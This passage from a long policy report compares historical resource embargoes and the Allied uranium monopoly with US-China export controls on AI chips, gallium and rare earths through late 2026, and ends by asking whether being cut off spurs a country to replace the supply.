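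Newer datasets are much larger. The Global Sanctions Database, which Veetil cites, lists 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, but more cases don't settle how to define success. Most of the sanctions in these lists restrict trade, aid or finance in general. Few cut off one input that the target can hardly replace, so a success rate of about a third is only a rough starting point for gallium or chips.

### What AI supply chains share with these cases

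Gallium resembles nitrate more than oil. The method for recovering it outside China already exists, so a country that lost Chinese gallium would start from a position like Germany's in 1914, when it lost Chilean nitrate but already knew how to make synthetic ammonia. Gallium is also cheap to stockpile, whereas Japan needed tank farms for its 54 million barrels of oil. Germany had a working ammonia plant at Oppau, but China has no equivalent for the most advanced lithography machines.

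Traders can reroute gallium much as oil companies rerouted oil in 1973. A ban on selling advanced chips to one country is harder to get around, because the chips come from a few factories and sellers know most of their large customers, though smugglers still get chips through.

The worst part of the 1941 oil embargo for Japan was that its position weakened every month. AI developers cut off from chips could face a similar decline, because chips are hard to stockpile and a rival that could still buy them would pull further ahead. If Taiwan's imports were cut off, its 11-day supply of liquefied natural gas would run down far faster than Japan's oil did. Neither shortage would necessarily lead to war, but both would give a government less time to negotiate.

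The 1941 oil embargo relied on export licenses, as do today's controls on chips and minerals. Licenses let a leader cut supply gradually, but only if the officials who process the applications follow the plan. Roosevelt wanted a partial embargo, but it became total because his officials approved no licenses. A Chinese buyer of chips or an American buyer of gallium who waits months for a license can't easily tell whether the delay is deliberate, and may prepare for a complete cutoff that nobody has ordered.

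## Did control of uranium slow the nuclear arms race?

The suppliers in those four cases wanted a concession or a victory, but in 1944 the United States and Britain set out to corner the world's uranium so they could stay ahead in a new technology. A bomb maker needs either uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes from the rest, so both routes start with uranium ore.

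### Buying up the ore

In June 1944 the two governments created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, which reactors can also turn into bomb material. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project sent tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress.

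The richest known uranium ore was in the Belgian Congo. In *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944), Belgium agreed that the Congo's mining company would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tons) of uranium oxide. For ten years after that, the United States and Britain would have first refusal on all Congolese uranium. The first contract covered more than six times what the first two Soviet reactors would need.

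Groves told officials that the Trust's policy was to seek exclusive control of all deposits, wherever they were, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. He hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years, and he said there was no evidence of any high-grade ore in the Soviet Union.

*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a letter of December 3, 1945, reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of current uranium output. But Russia and Argentina had 65 percent of the large, low-grade deposits that might be developed in a decade or more if cost didn't matter. Groves thought Russia could probably not use its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded." The 97 percent figure had the same weakness as a concentration index based on production, because it covered only uranium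 being sold in 1945. Hardly anyone had looked for uranium by then, since its main prewar use was as a yellow pigment.

According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union, working in secret, would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. In public he cited weak Soviet industry and poor engineers. He could not mention the Trust's secret hold on the ore.

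### Poor ore and a German windfall

The Soviet government ordered uranium mining to begin in November 1942, at Taboshar in Tajikistan. Donkeys and camels carried the ore along mountain paths. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, each ton of 40 percent uranium concentrate required about 2,000 tons of ore, or at least 20,000 donkey loads. The secret police took over the mines in December 1944 and sent in prisoners. By May 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, had seven tons of uranium oxide, according to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000). He needed about 200 tons of pure metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a larger one that would make plutonium.

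The ore was too poor to provide this quickly. In 1946 the main Central Asian mining enterprise dug 18,000 tons of it, according to Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*. The ore was about 0.07 percent uranium, and the plants recovered 56 percent of that on average, so the yield was

18,000 × 0.0007 × 0.56 ≈ 7 tons.

At that rate, supplying both reactors would have taken 28 years. Ore from the richest Congolese deposits was more than half uranium, so producing a ton of metal took only a few tons of it, compared with about 2,600 tons of poorer ore.

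The Soviet Union got its first large supply of uranium from Germany, which had taken it from Belgium during the war. In the spring of 1945, the physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin followed company records to a town called Neustadt. They searched nine of the ten Neustadts in the Soviet zone before finding more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a leather tannery in the last. In total, Soviet teams brought home about 300 tons of uranium compounds. They might have found more, but American troops had already removed 1,000 tons of oxide from territory due to pass to the Soviet Union, the historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

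Eastern Europe provided the next supply. The Red Army controlled the old uranium mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, and in 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Ichikawa reports that this ore was about twice as rich as Central Asia's. The Soviet Union obtained 101 tons of uranium in 1946, 62 of them from abroad.

Stalin met Groves's condition by ignoring the cost. Holloway cites official figures of more than 600,000 people in the Soviet project in 1951, about half mining uranium or prospecting for it. Other counts of the miners are much lower. Medvedev reports that in 1950 the Central Asian enterprise employed 18,000 people, 7,210 of them prisoners, and processed over 600,000 tons of ore. At the 1946 yield, that year's ore was enough to supply both of the first reactors.

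### How much time the shortage cost

The first Soviet reactor started up on December 25, 1946, with 46 tons of uranium. The plutonium reactor, which used 150 tons, followed in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, about four years after the first American test.

Historians agree that the ore shortage slowed the Soviet nuclear program but disagree on how much. Gordin counts it among the main causes of delay, while Mellor, in *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021), thinks it stalled the program only briefly. The most specific estimate is Kurchatov's. According to Khariton, he believed the uranium found in Germany had saved a year on the first reactor, but this doesn't show how long the shortage delayed the program even with that uranium.

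Production figures roughly support Kurchatov's claim. At the average 1946 rate, Soviet and East European sources would not have supplied 46 tons until about June 1946, a year after the German uranium arrived. Since output was rising, the real date would probably have been later.

Dates also limit how long the delay can have been. Stalin ordered a crash program in August 1945, after Hiroshima, and the first reactor ran 16 months later. Some of that time was spent building the reactor and learning to make pure metal, so the shortage probably delayed the program by less than a year up to that point. The Soviet Union then took 32 months to go from its first reactor to its first bomb test, almost exactly as long as the United States had taken. According to the Nuclear Museum, the plutonium reactor did not work satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948. Holloway's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*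 (2004) describes start-up problems there and at the uranium enrichment plant.

Comparing the Soviet and American timelines may understate the delay caused by the uranium shortage. Soviet spies had supplied details of the American bomb, so Kurchatov might have beaten the American pace if he had had plenty of ore. The shortage also led him to build a plutonium bomb first, because a reactor leaves nearly all its uranium-235 unused and the uranium can be recovered. Before Hiroshima, the Soviet government gave the project low priority, so it lacked ore partly because it had not looked for it. A total delay of about a year seems plausible, or about a quarter of the time in which only the United States had the bomb.

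The shortage did not last. Soviet geologists began searching from trains and aircraft with radiation detectors, and from the mid-1950s they found large deposits in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. According to Ichikawa, their estimate of Soviet reserves rose from about 1,400 tons at the start of 1947 to 265,000 by the mid-1960s. Supply also grew in the United States after the government guaranteed uranium prices in 1948 and offered a bonus for new finds. Prospectors in the American West found so much that officials were limiting purchases a decade later.

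### The illusion of control

The ore monopoly also misled the American government about its lead. In October 1946 the CIA's forerunner predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 most likely, and it repeated that forecast five days before the Soviet test (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). The analysts relied heavily on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good ore in the Soviet Union.

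The analysts had better evidence from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in East Germany. In January 1947 a source there reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which chemists use to turn uranium oxide into metal. All of American industry made three to five tons of calcium a year. Each month's shipments were enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. In June the analysts concluded that the Soviet Union seemed to be building two plutonium reactors, but they trusted the estimate of its ore reserves over the evidence of the shipments and judged that the reserves could not support a project of that size.

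*On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an account by the CIA veteran Lowenhaupt, describes how Western intelligence also obtained a shipping bill for three wagons of calcium bound for a Soviet uranium plant. The materials therefore revealed a secret program even without an inspection agreement, but the analysts did not change their minds about the ore.

### A plan to own every mine

While the Trust bought ore to keep it from the Soviet Union, American officials were working on a plan to take it away from every country. Dean Acheson, whose department had refused Japan's oil licenses in 1941, led the committee responsible for the plan. A panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the proposal under David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity agency. The government published it in 1946 as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal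 Report*.

The panel based its plan on the physics of uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The panel wrote that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Uranium also had few commercial uses. The panel believed that rich ore occurred only in special geological conditions, so inspectors would have limited areas to watch.

Under the panel's plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful uranium and thorium deposit and run the mines, refineries and dangerous reactors. Countries could use less dangerous reactors under license. The panel rejected a simpler treaty in which each country promised to mine only for peaceful purposes, because an inspector who finds a mine can't easily tell what its owner intends. If only the Authority may mine, any other mine is a violation, whatever its purpose.

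This plan could work even if uranium was not scarce. The panel expected prospectors to find many more deposits, and the Authority would keep looking for them. The plan's weak point was its assumption about which kinds of deposits could supply uranium. Soviet engineers were soon extracting it from iron mines in Ukraine and using ore that was only 0.02 percent uranium, so the Authority would have had to watch more places, and more ordinary ones, than the panel thought.

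President Harry Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch did so in June 1946, with important changes. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing bombs first, then setting up controls.

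The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on more of the science than the politics. The UN Atomic Energy Commission accepted in its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) that uranium and thorium were the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel. It approved the American approach on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it was never adopted.

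The first Soviet reactor had started five days before that vote. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign geologists and handed over its new mines while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have had to share what it knew. The panel estimated that the information needed for the talks alone might shorten another country's five-year program by as much as a year. The Trust's hold on ore gave Washington little leverage in the talks, because the Soviet Union now had its own mines in Eastern Europe.

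### Counting the material

Governments later settled for a less ambitious system. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check it. Countries keep their own mines and reactors. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, well after it leaves the mine.

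Inspectors treat each plant like a bank account. Over a given period,

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 300 kilograms, adds 8,000, ships 7,950 and counts 330 at the end. The missing amount is 300 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 330 = 20 kilograms. The agency assumes that a first bomb takes about eight kilograms, so the missing plutonium could be enough for two. But the normal measurement error at such plants is about 1 percent of the material handled, or 80 kilograms, so the 20-kilogram gap could be measurement error. This difficulty led Lilienthal's panel to prefer ownership over inspection. Inspectors partly make up for it with cameras, seals and more frequent counts.

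Accounting for nuclear material has caught false declarations. In 1992, samples taken by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Accounting is much worse at finding material that nobody declared. The IAEA learned this in 1991, when the Gulf War exposed a secret enrichment program in Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since 1997, many countries have agreed to tell the IAEA about their mines and to let it take samples at more sites.

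Controlling uranium was a weak way to deny a rival the bomb, because a government willing to pay any price could find more ore. Uranium became useful for monitoring once countries agreed to let inspectors count it.

### How AI's inputs compare

| | Uranium | Gallium | Electricity | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How scarce is it? | Seemed rare, proved plentiful | Plentiful, but almost all refined in China | Plentiful in China, slow to connect in the United States | Made by very few factories |
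| How easy is it to detect? | Radioactive, so tiny samples reveal it | Gives off no signal | Large sites need power lines and give off heat | Easy to hide singly, hard to hide in use by the thousand |
| Does use consume it? | Slowly, and some becomes long-lived plutonium | No, it stays in the part | At once | No, but it ages within years |
| What else is it for? | Almost nothing in 1945, power stations since | Phones, radar, lasers | Nearly everything | Serving customers, science, other software |

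Gallium most resembles uranium ore as a way to deny rivals a material, because other countries have it in their own bauxite and could probably replace the Chinese supply with much less effort than the Soviet Union spent on uranium. Tracking gallium shipments is a poor way to monitor who is training a model, because gallium has many ordinary uses and an accelerator's power and optical parts contain very little of it.

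Advanced chips are harder to replace than uranium ore. The Soviet Union could find new deposits by sending out more geologists, but the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips have to be built. A chip cutoff is therefore likely to last longer than the uranium shortage did, though Groves also thought the Soviet Union would need decades to build its reactors and chemical plants, and it built them sooner. Chips are also the AI input that can be tracked most like uranium, because they come from few factories and each one can carry a serial number. Proposals to monitor AI chips and power build on this.

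The civilian uses of AI chips do not by themselves rule out monitoring them. Nuclear power created an enormous civilian market for uranium, and inspectors handled this by measuring the quantities at each plant. But power stations and bombs need uranium enriched to very different degrees, which inspectors can measure, whereas the same chip can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to training a more dangerous model. Inspectors would therefore have to track what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

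The thresholds would also have to change over time. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the agency can keep its threshold at eight kilograms. But researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute, so a number of chips that was harmless when negotiators chose it might later become dangerous.

A finished AI model also differs from plutonium because it is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it without using more of the material that inspectors counted. A country that diverts plutonium has a fixed amount of metal, which it must store and which inspectors may later find.

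## How have the United States and China used minerals and chips against each other?

The United States and China each control something the other needs, and both restrict it through export licenses. The United States and Britain, by contrast, tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union by buying it. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in 2022. China responded with controls on gallium in 2023 and rare earths in 2025, and the resulting shortage of magnets stopped car factories within weeks. It is less clear that the mineral controls got China any chips, because tariffs, company lobbying and domestic politics were also pushing Washington to make concessions.

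### Chips, then gallium

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, began requiring licenses to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Exporters could expect BIS to refuse these licenses. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just below the limits, and a year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those limits. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does about 15 percent as many calculations per second as its H100 but has fast memory, so it suits inference better than training.

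China's first mineral controls came between those two American rules. On July 3, 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its own controls on chipmaking machines, China's Commerce Ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licenses from August 1. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, while exporters waited for their first licenses. Trade then resumed.

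On December 2, 2024, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and added about 140 companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of organizations that American firms may supply only with a license. China retaliated the next day with Notice 46, which bans the export of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. Under the notice, officials refuse in principle to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to any American buyer, and they check graphite buyers more closely. China also threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes these Chinese goods on to the United States.

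The ban led to no visible concession. Six weeks later, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world.

### The magnet shortage of 2025

The next round began over tariffs rather than chips. On April 2, 2025, President Donald Trump announced steep tariffs on nearly every country. On April 4, China began requiring licenses for exports to any country of seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and of magnets that contain them. The same day, it barred dual-use exports to 16 American companies and organizations.

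Chinese officials approved export licenses slowly. In May China exported 1,238 tons of rare-earth magnets, 74 percent less than a year earlier, and only 46 tons went to the United States. Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week, Suzuki stopped making its Swift car, and several European parts makers shut production lines.

Washington had meanwhile tightened its chip controls again. On April 9 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license. This in practice stopped sales, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer sell. By then the two countries were raising tariffs on each other every few days, to 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones.

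At talks in Geneva on May 10 and 11, the two governments agreed to cut those tariffs for 90 days, to 30 percent on Chinese goods and 10 percent on American goods. China also promised to lift the non-tariff measures it had taken since April 2. American officials soon complained that China was still slow to license magnet exports, while Chinese officials objected to new American guidance against using chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. In late May the United States stopped sales of chip design software, jet engine parts and ethane to China.

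The two sides met again in London on June 9 and 10 and agreed to undo these steps. China's magnet exports to the United States rose to 353 tons in June, and in early July Washington allowed sales of the software to resume. On July 14 Nvidia said the U.S. government had assured it of licenses for the H20. In August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China.

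Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the US ban began.

### Six rules and a truce

On September 29, 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, which added thousands of subsidiaries. China responded on October 9 with six notices that added five more rare earths to its licensing list, along with refining equipment, battery materials and technical know-how. The broadest notice would have required a Chinese license for goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Chinese officials would have decided case by case on supplies for making the most advanced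 chips. The rule copied the US practice of controlling foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 percent. He and President Xi Jinping then met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a one-year truce. The United States cut one of its tariffs from 20 to 10 percent and suspended the rule on subsidiaries. One day before four of the six October notices were due to take effect, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended all six until November 10, 2026. MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended the second clause of Notice 46, on gallium and germanium, until November 27, 2026.

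The truce left two important Chinese controls in place. China still banned dual-use exports to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes. It also still required licenses to export the seven rare earths it had restricted in April 2025, although the White House had announced that China would in effect remove this requirement.

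### Licensed chips that China mostly didn't take

On December 8, 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which does nearly seven times as many calculations per second as the H20, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official, with officials now judging applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming a refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include independent laboratory testing of every shipment and a list of remote users in China and seven other places.

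Chinese companies and their suppliers sought 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, including some for Alibaba and Tencent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If the approved chips each drew as much power as an H200, together they would need a little over a gigawatt, about as much as one of the largest American data centers.

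Few of the AI chips Washington had approved for China had arrived by the summer. The records carry the label "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). On July 14, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent each had about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington had cleared each of them to buy (Reuters, citing the Financial Times, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

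Those 20,000 chips are about 2 percent of the number approved, and Beijing was largely responsible for the gap. It wanted the companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers would have customers. It was issuing its own import licenses case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

### Summits and tighter rules

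Trump and Xi met in May 2026, in September at the White House, and in November in Shenzhen. Before the May summit, both governments were considering extending their truce, though American buyers were still short of rare earths. The White House had recently asked Beijing to approve supplies for a large American company that was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026).

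On May 31, about two weeks after that summit, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need licenses for advanced chips wherever they operate, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs one too. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had left this requirement in doubt. China's Commerce Ministry protested on June 4 but took no other public step (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)).

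The guidance still let a Chinese company rent chips from a foreign data center that it didn't own. On November 16 BIS filed a rule to restrict that, and it took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four main changes:

- An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
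- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer isn't a restricted AI chip.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

The rule measures compute by multiplying a chip's trillions of calculations per second by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, so

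12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

A group of that size draws about one megawatt, a thousandth of what a one-gigawatt site draws. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

China's Commerce Ministry said on November 17 that the US rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). On November 24, three days before its pause on gallium export restrictions was due to expire, the ministry extended the pause.

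China's pauses end on January 10 or January 27, 2027, depending on the measure. The commerce ministry's notice, signed on November 23, suspends the second clause of Notice 46, which covers gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite. That suspension runs from November 28 to January 27 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). The pause on the October 2025 rare-earth rules ends on January 10 (The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026)). The suspension of the ban on supplying the 16 American organizations also ends that day, after the ministry extended it by two months following an eighth round of trade talks (凤凰网's *商务部：暂停实施2025年第21号公告的相关措施2个月* (2026)).

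The first pauses ran for about a year, and these run for two months. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) points out that Beijing could have retaliated without writing a new rule by letting the gallium pause lapse. The newspaper gives several reasons for Beijing's patience. Xi wants calm relations before a party leadership congress in 2027, Chinese officials want to see how strictly Washington enforces its rule, and the two presidents will meet again in December. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University, told the paper that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American step goes further.

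### What happened to prices and volumes

China's April 2025 export licensing has outlasted most of the tariffs that provoked it. Reuters calculated from customs data that in the year or so after the licensing began, China exported about half as much yttrium, dysprosium and terbium as in the 12 months before. The quantities are often only tens of tons, so the drop barely affects total rare earth exports, which had almost recovered.

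Prices outside China rose four- to fivefold for dysprosium and terbium and about 140-fold for yttrium. Magnet buyers paid 1.5 to three times the old price. Some American aerospace companies paused production because they lacked yttrium, which protects turbine blades from heat. Chip factories also use yttrium, but the publicly reported stoppages were in aircraft and car production. Chip factories can probably outbid other buyers for yttrium, as they did for helium, but the 140-fold price rise suggests that little is available to buy.

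The gallium ban had a weaker effect. American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, though gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Shortly before the ban, USGS researchers estimated that a complete cutoff of gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion a year, or about 0.01% of GDP.

Scope probably explains much of the difference in effect. Notice 46 applied only to American buyers, so traders elsewhere could resell the metal to them despite the threat of legal action. The rare-earth licenses applied to every country, so buyers had no unrestricted market to turn to. They also hit the car industry, which employs many people and keeps small stocks.

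### Did minerals buy chips?

If restricting mineral exports won China access to chips, Washington should have loosened its chip controls soon after the restrictions, with no other obvious reason to do so, and China should have obtained chips it could not get before. The main American concessions only partly meet these conditions.

| American concession | What came just before | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
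| Tariffs cut from 145 to 30 percent, May 2025 | Rare-earth licensing in April | China's 125 percent tariff, falling markets |
| Chip design software released, July 2025 | Magnet exports recovered | None needed, since Washington had withheld it for this trade |
| H20 sales allowed, July 2025 | Magnet exports recovered | Nvidia's lobbying, fear of losing customers to Huawei |
| Rule on subsidiaries suspended, November 2025 | China's October rules | Complaints from American companies |
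| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | No new mineral threat | Nvidia's lobbying, 25 percent of the revenue |

The design software and the rule on subsidiaries look most like direct exchanges, because each side gave back something it had recently taken away. Washington had withheld the software for about six weeks, and it suspended the rule on subsidiaries six weeks after introducing it. China regained the position it had held that spring or summer but got no new chips.

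The US decision to allow H20 sales to China again is the best evidence that China used minerals to gain access to chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration had put the H20 into the deal over magnets. A month earlier, though, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told senators there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. Lutnick may have been describing a decision made for other reasons as part of a bargain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump days before the announcement, and some officials argued that selling the H20 would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Minerals probably helped, since the reversal came so soon after the London trade talks. But H20 sales to China had been legal until April, so China only regained access it had lost three months earlier.

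Access to Nvidia's H200 chip was a real gain for China, but it is the gain that minerals explain least. Trump allowed the sales five weeks after the truce, when China had already suspended its mineral export rules and was threatening nothing new. A share of the revenue for the US government and Huang's access to the president are simpler explanations. The truce may still have made the sales easier, because an administration that expected another magnet shortage might have been less willing to sell chips to its rival. It might also have been more willing, in order to placate China, and the public record isn't enough to tell which.

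The rules of May and November 2026 count against the idea that minerals protect China from new controls. Washington issued both while China was keeping its side of the truce and American buyers were still short of heavy rare earths. American politics explains the timing of the November rule better than anything Beijing did. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Huang had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). BIS (2026) says its own rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen.

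Minerals may have had more influence on controls that Washington delayed. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account, saying that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, and Justice then took the lead in a criminal case. If Trump is right, fear of Chinese retaliation gave Chinese companies extra months of access to chips in Southeast Asia, and that delay would not appear on any list of concessions.

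### Japan got less

Japan, the largest maker of rare-earth magnets outside China, has fared worse than the United States. Reuters found that in the year or so after April 2025, Japan received only 4 percent as much dysprosium as in the previous 12 months.

A dispute over Taiwan then led China to tighten export controls on Japan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition for Japan to use force. China demanded that she retract the statement. On January 6, 2026, it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to any other buyer whose use of them would strengthen that military. In February it barred such exports to 20 Japanese companies and organizations. The American pauses don't cover these measures, and in late November it was uncertain whether Japan would get similar relief on rare earths.

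The quarrel can't explain the whole shortage. For Japan to average only 4 percent over the full period, deliveries must have already collapsed in 2025, before Takaichi spoke. Germany received no dysprosium at all, though it had no comparable dispute with Beijing. China may want to help its own magnet makers, which win orders when foreign competitors can't get dysprosium, and to stop Japanese and German firms from passing the metal on. The customs figures cover small quantities and leave out dysprosium already inside finished magnets, so they may overstate the shortage at Japanese and German factories.

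Japan could withhold chipmaking supplies from China. Its companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive film that chip factories print on, and many of the machines that apply it. Since July 2023 it has required licenses to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. But it has not openly threatened to cut off Chinese factories over rare earths, and its companies would lose some of their biggest customers if it did. The United States, by contrast, showed in May 2025 that it would stop selling software, engine parts and ethane within weeks. It is also China's largest national export market, so it could raise tariffs on Chinese goods.

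The demands also differed. Washington and Beijing were bargaining over tariffs, licenses and purchases of soybeans and aircraft, on which each could make small concessions. China wanted Japan's prime minister to retract a statement about national defense, which no Japanese government could easily do. The contrast suggests that willingness to retaliate matters at least as much as what a country could withhold, but the evidence is limited to three countries, all of them short of some rare earths.

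### Which moves changed China's compute

The truce left in place the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 and the memory restrictions of 2024, which limit what Chinese developers can buy. The best American accelerators have been banned throughout. The H20 ban stopped Chinese companies from buying that chip for three months, though Beijing probably reduced purchases more by discouraging them afterward. Allowing H200 sales to China could have added a great deal of compute, but it had added about 20,000 chips by August.

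The November 2026 rule could matter more than any of the bargaining since the memory restrictions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggling, The Straits Times reports. If the rule ended both and nothing replaced them, China would have about 60 percent of the forecast compute.

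If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's scenario, Chinese research would then run at √0.6, or about 77 percent, of its expected speed. In Gan's simulation, a similar slowdown added about six weeks to the follower's catch-up time. If enforcement stopped only half of the renting and smuggling, research would slow by about 11 percent. Both figures are rough. The slowdown could be smaller because Chinese companies would buy more domestic chips, or larger because the leading developers may rely on rented compute more than the national average.

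The rule also conflicts with Beijing's plan for companies to keep most of their H200 chips abroad, because the rule restricts data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies. The rule's stated aim is to undermine those companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The News International reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have already halted some shipments to Chinese buyers.

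China's mineral controls have had no comparable effect on American developers. They have not visibly slowed an American training run or given any company a new reason to cut its safety tests. The controls caused shortages in the car, aircraft and magnet industries, while the supply of AI chips kept growing. The gallium ban, the October 2025 rules and the pauses did change what each government could threaten, and they helped China regain access to the H20 chip and chip design software through the 2025 talks.

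The deadlines could still affect how fast Chinese developers work. A company that may lose its rented chips after February 17 has a reason to run its largest training jobs before then. China's pause on the gallium ban ends three weeks earlier, so China must decide whether to renew the pause before it knows how many data centers the United States will license.

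## Does being cut off push a country to replace the supply?

The United States and China each did more to replace the other's supplies after being cut off, and both kept working on it during their truce. The United States and its partners are paying for refineries, magnet plants and stockpiles, while China is paying for chip factories and steering its companies toward domestic chips. The two efforts will take very different amounts of time. New plants could recover useful amounts of gallium outside China by about 2028, but Chinese companies will probably still make only a small fraction of the world's AI computing power in 2030.

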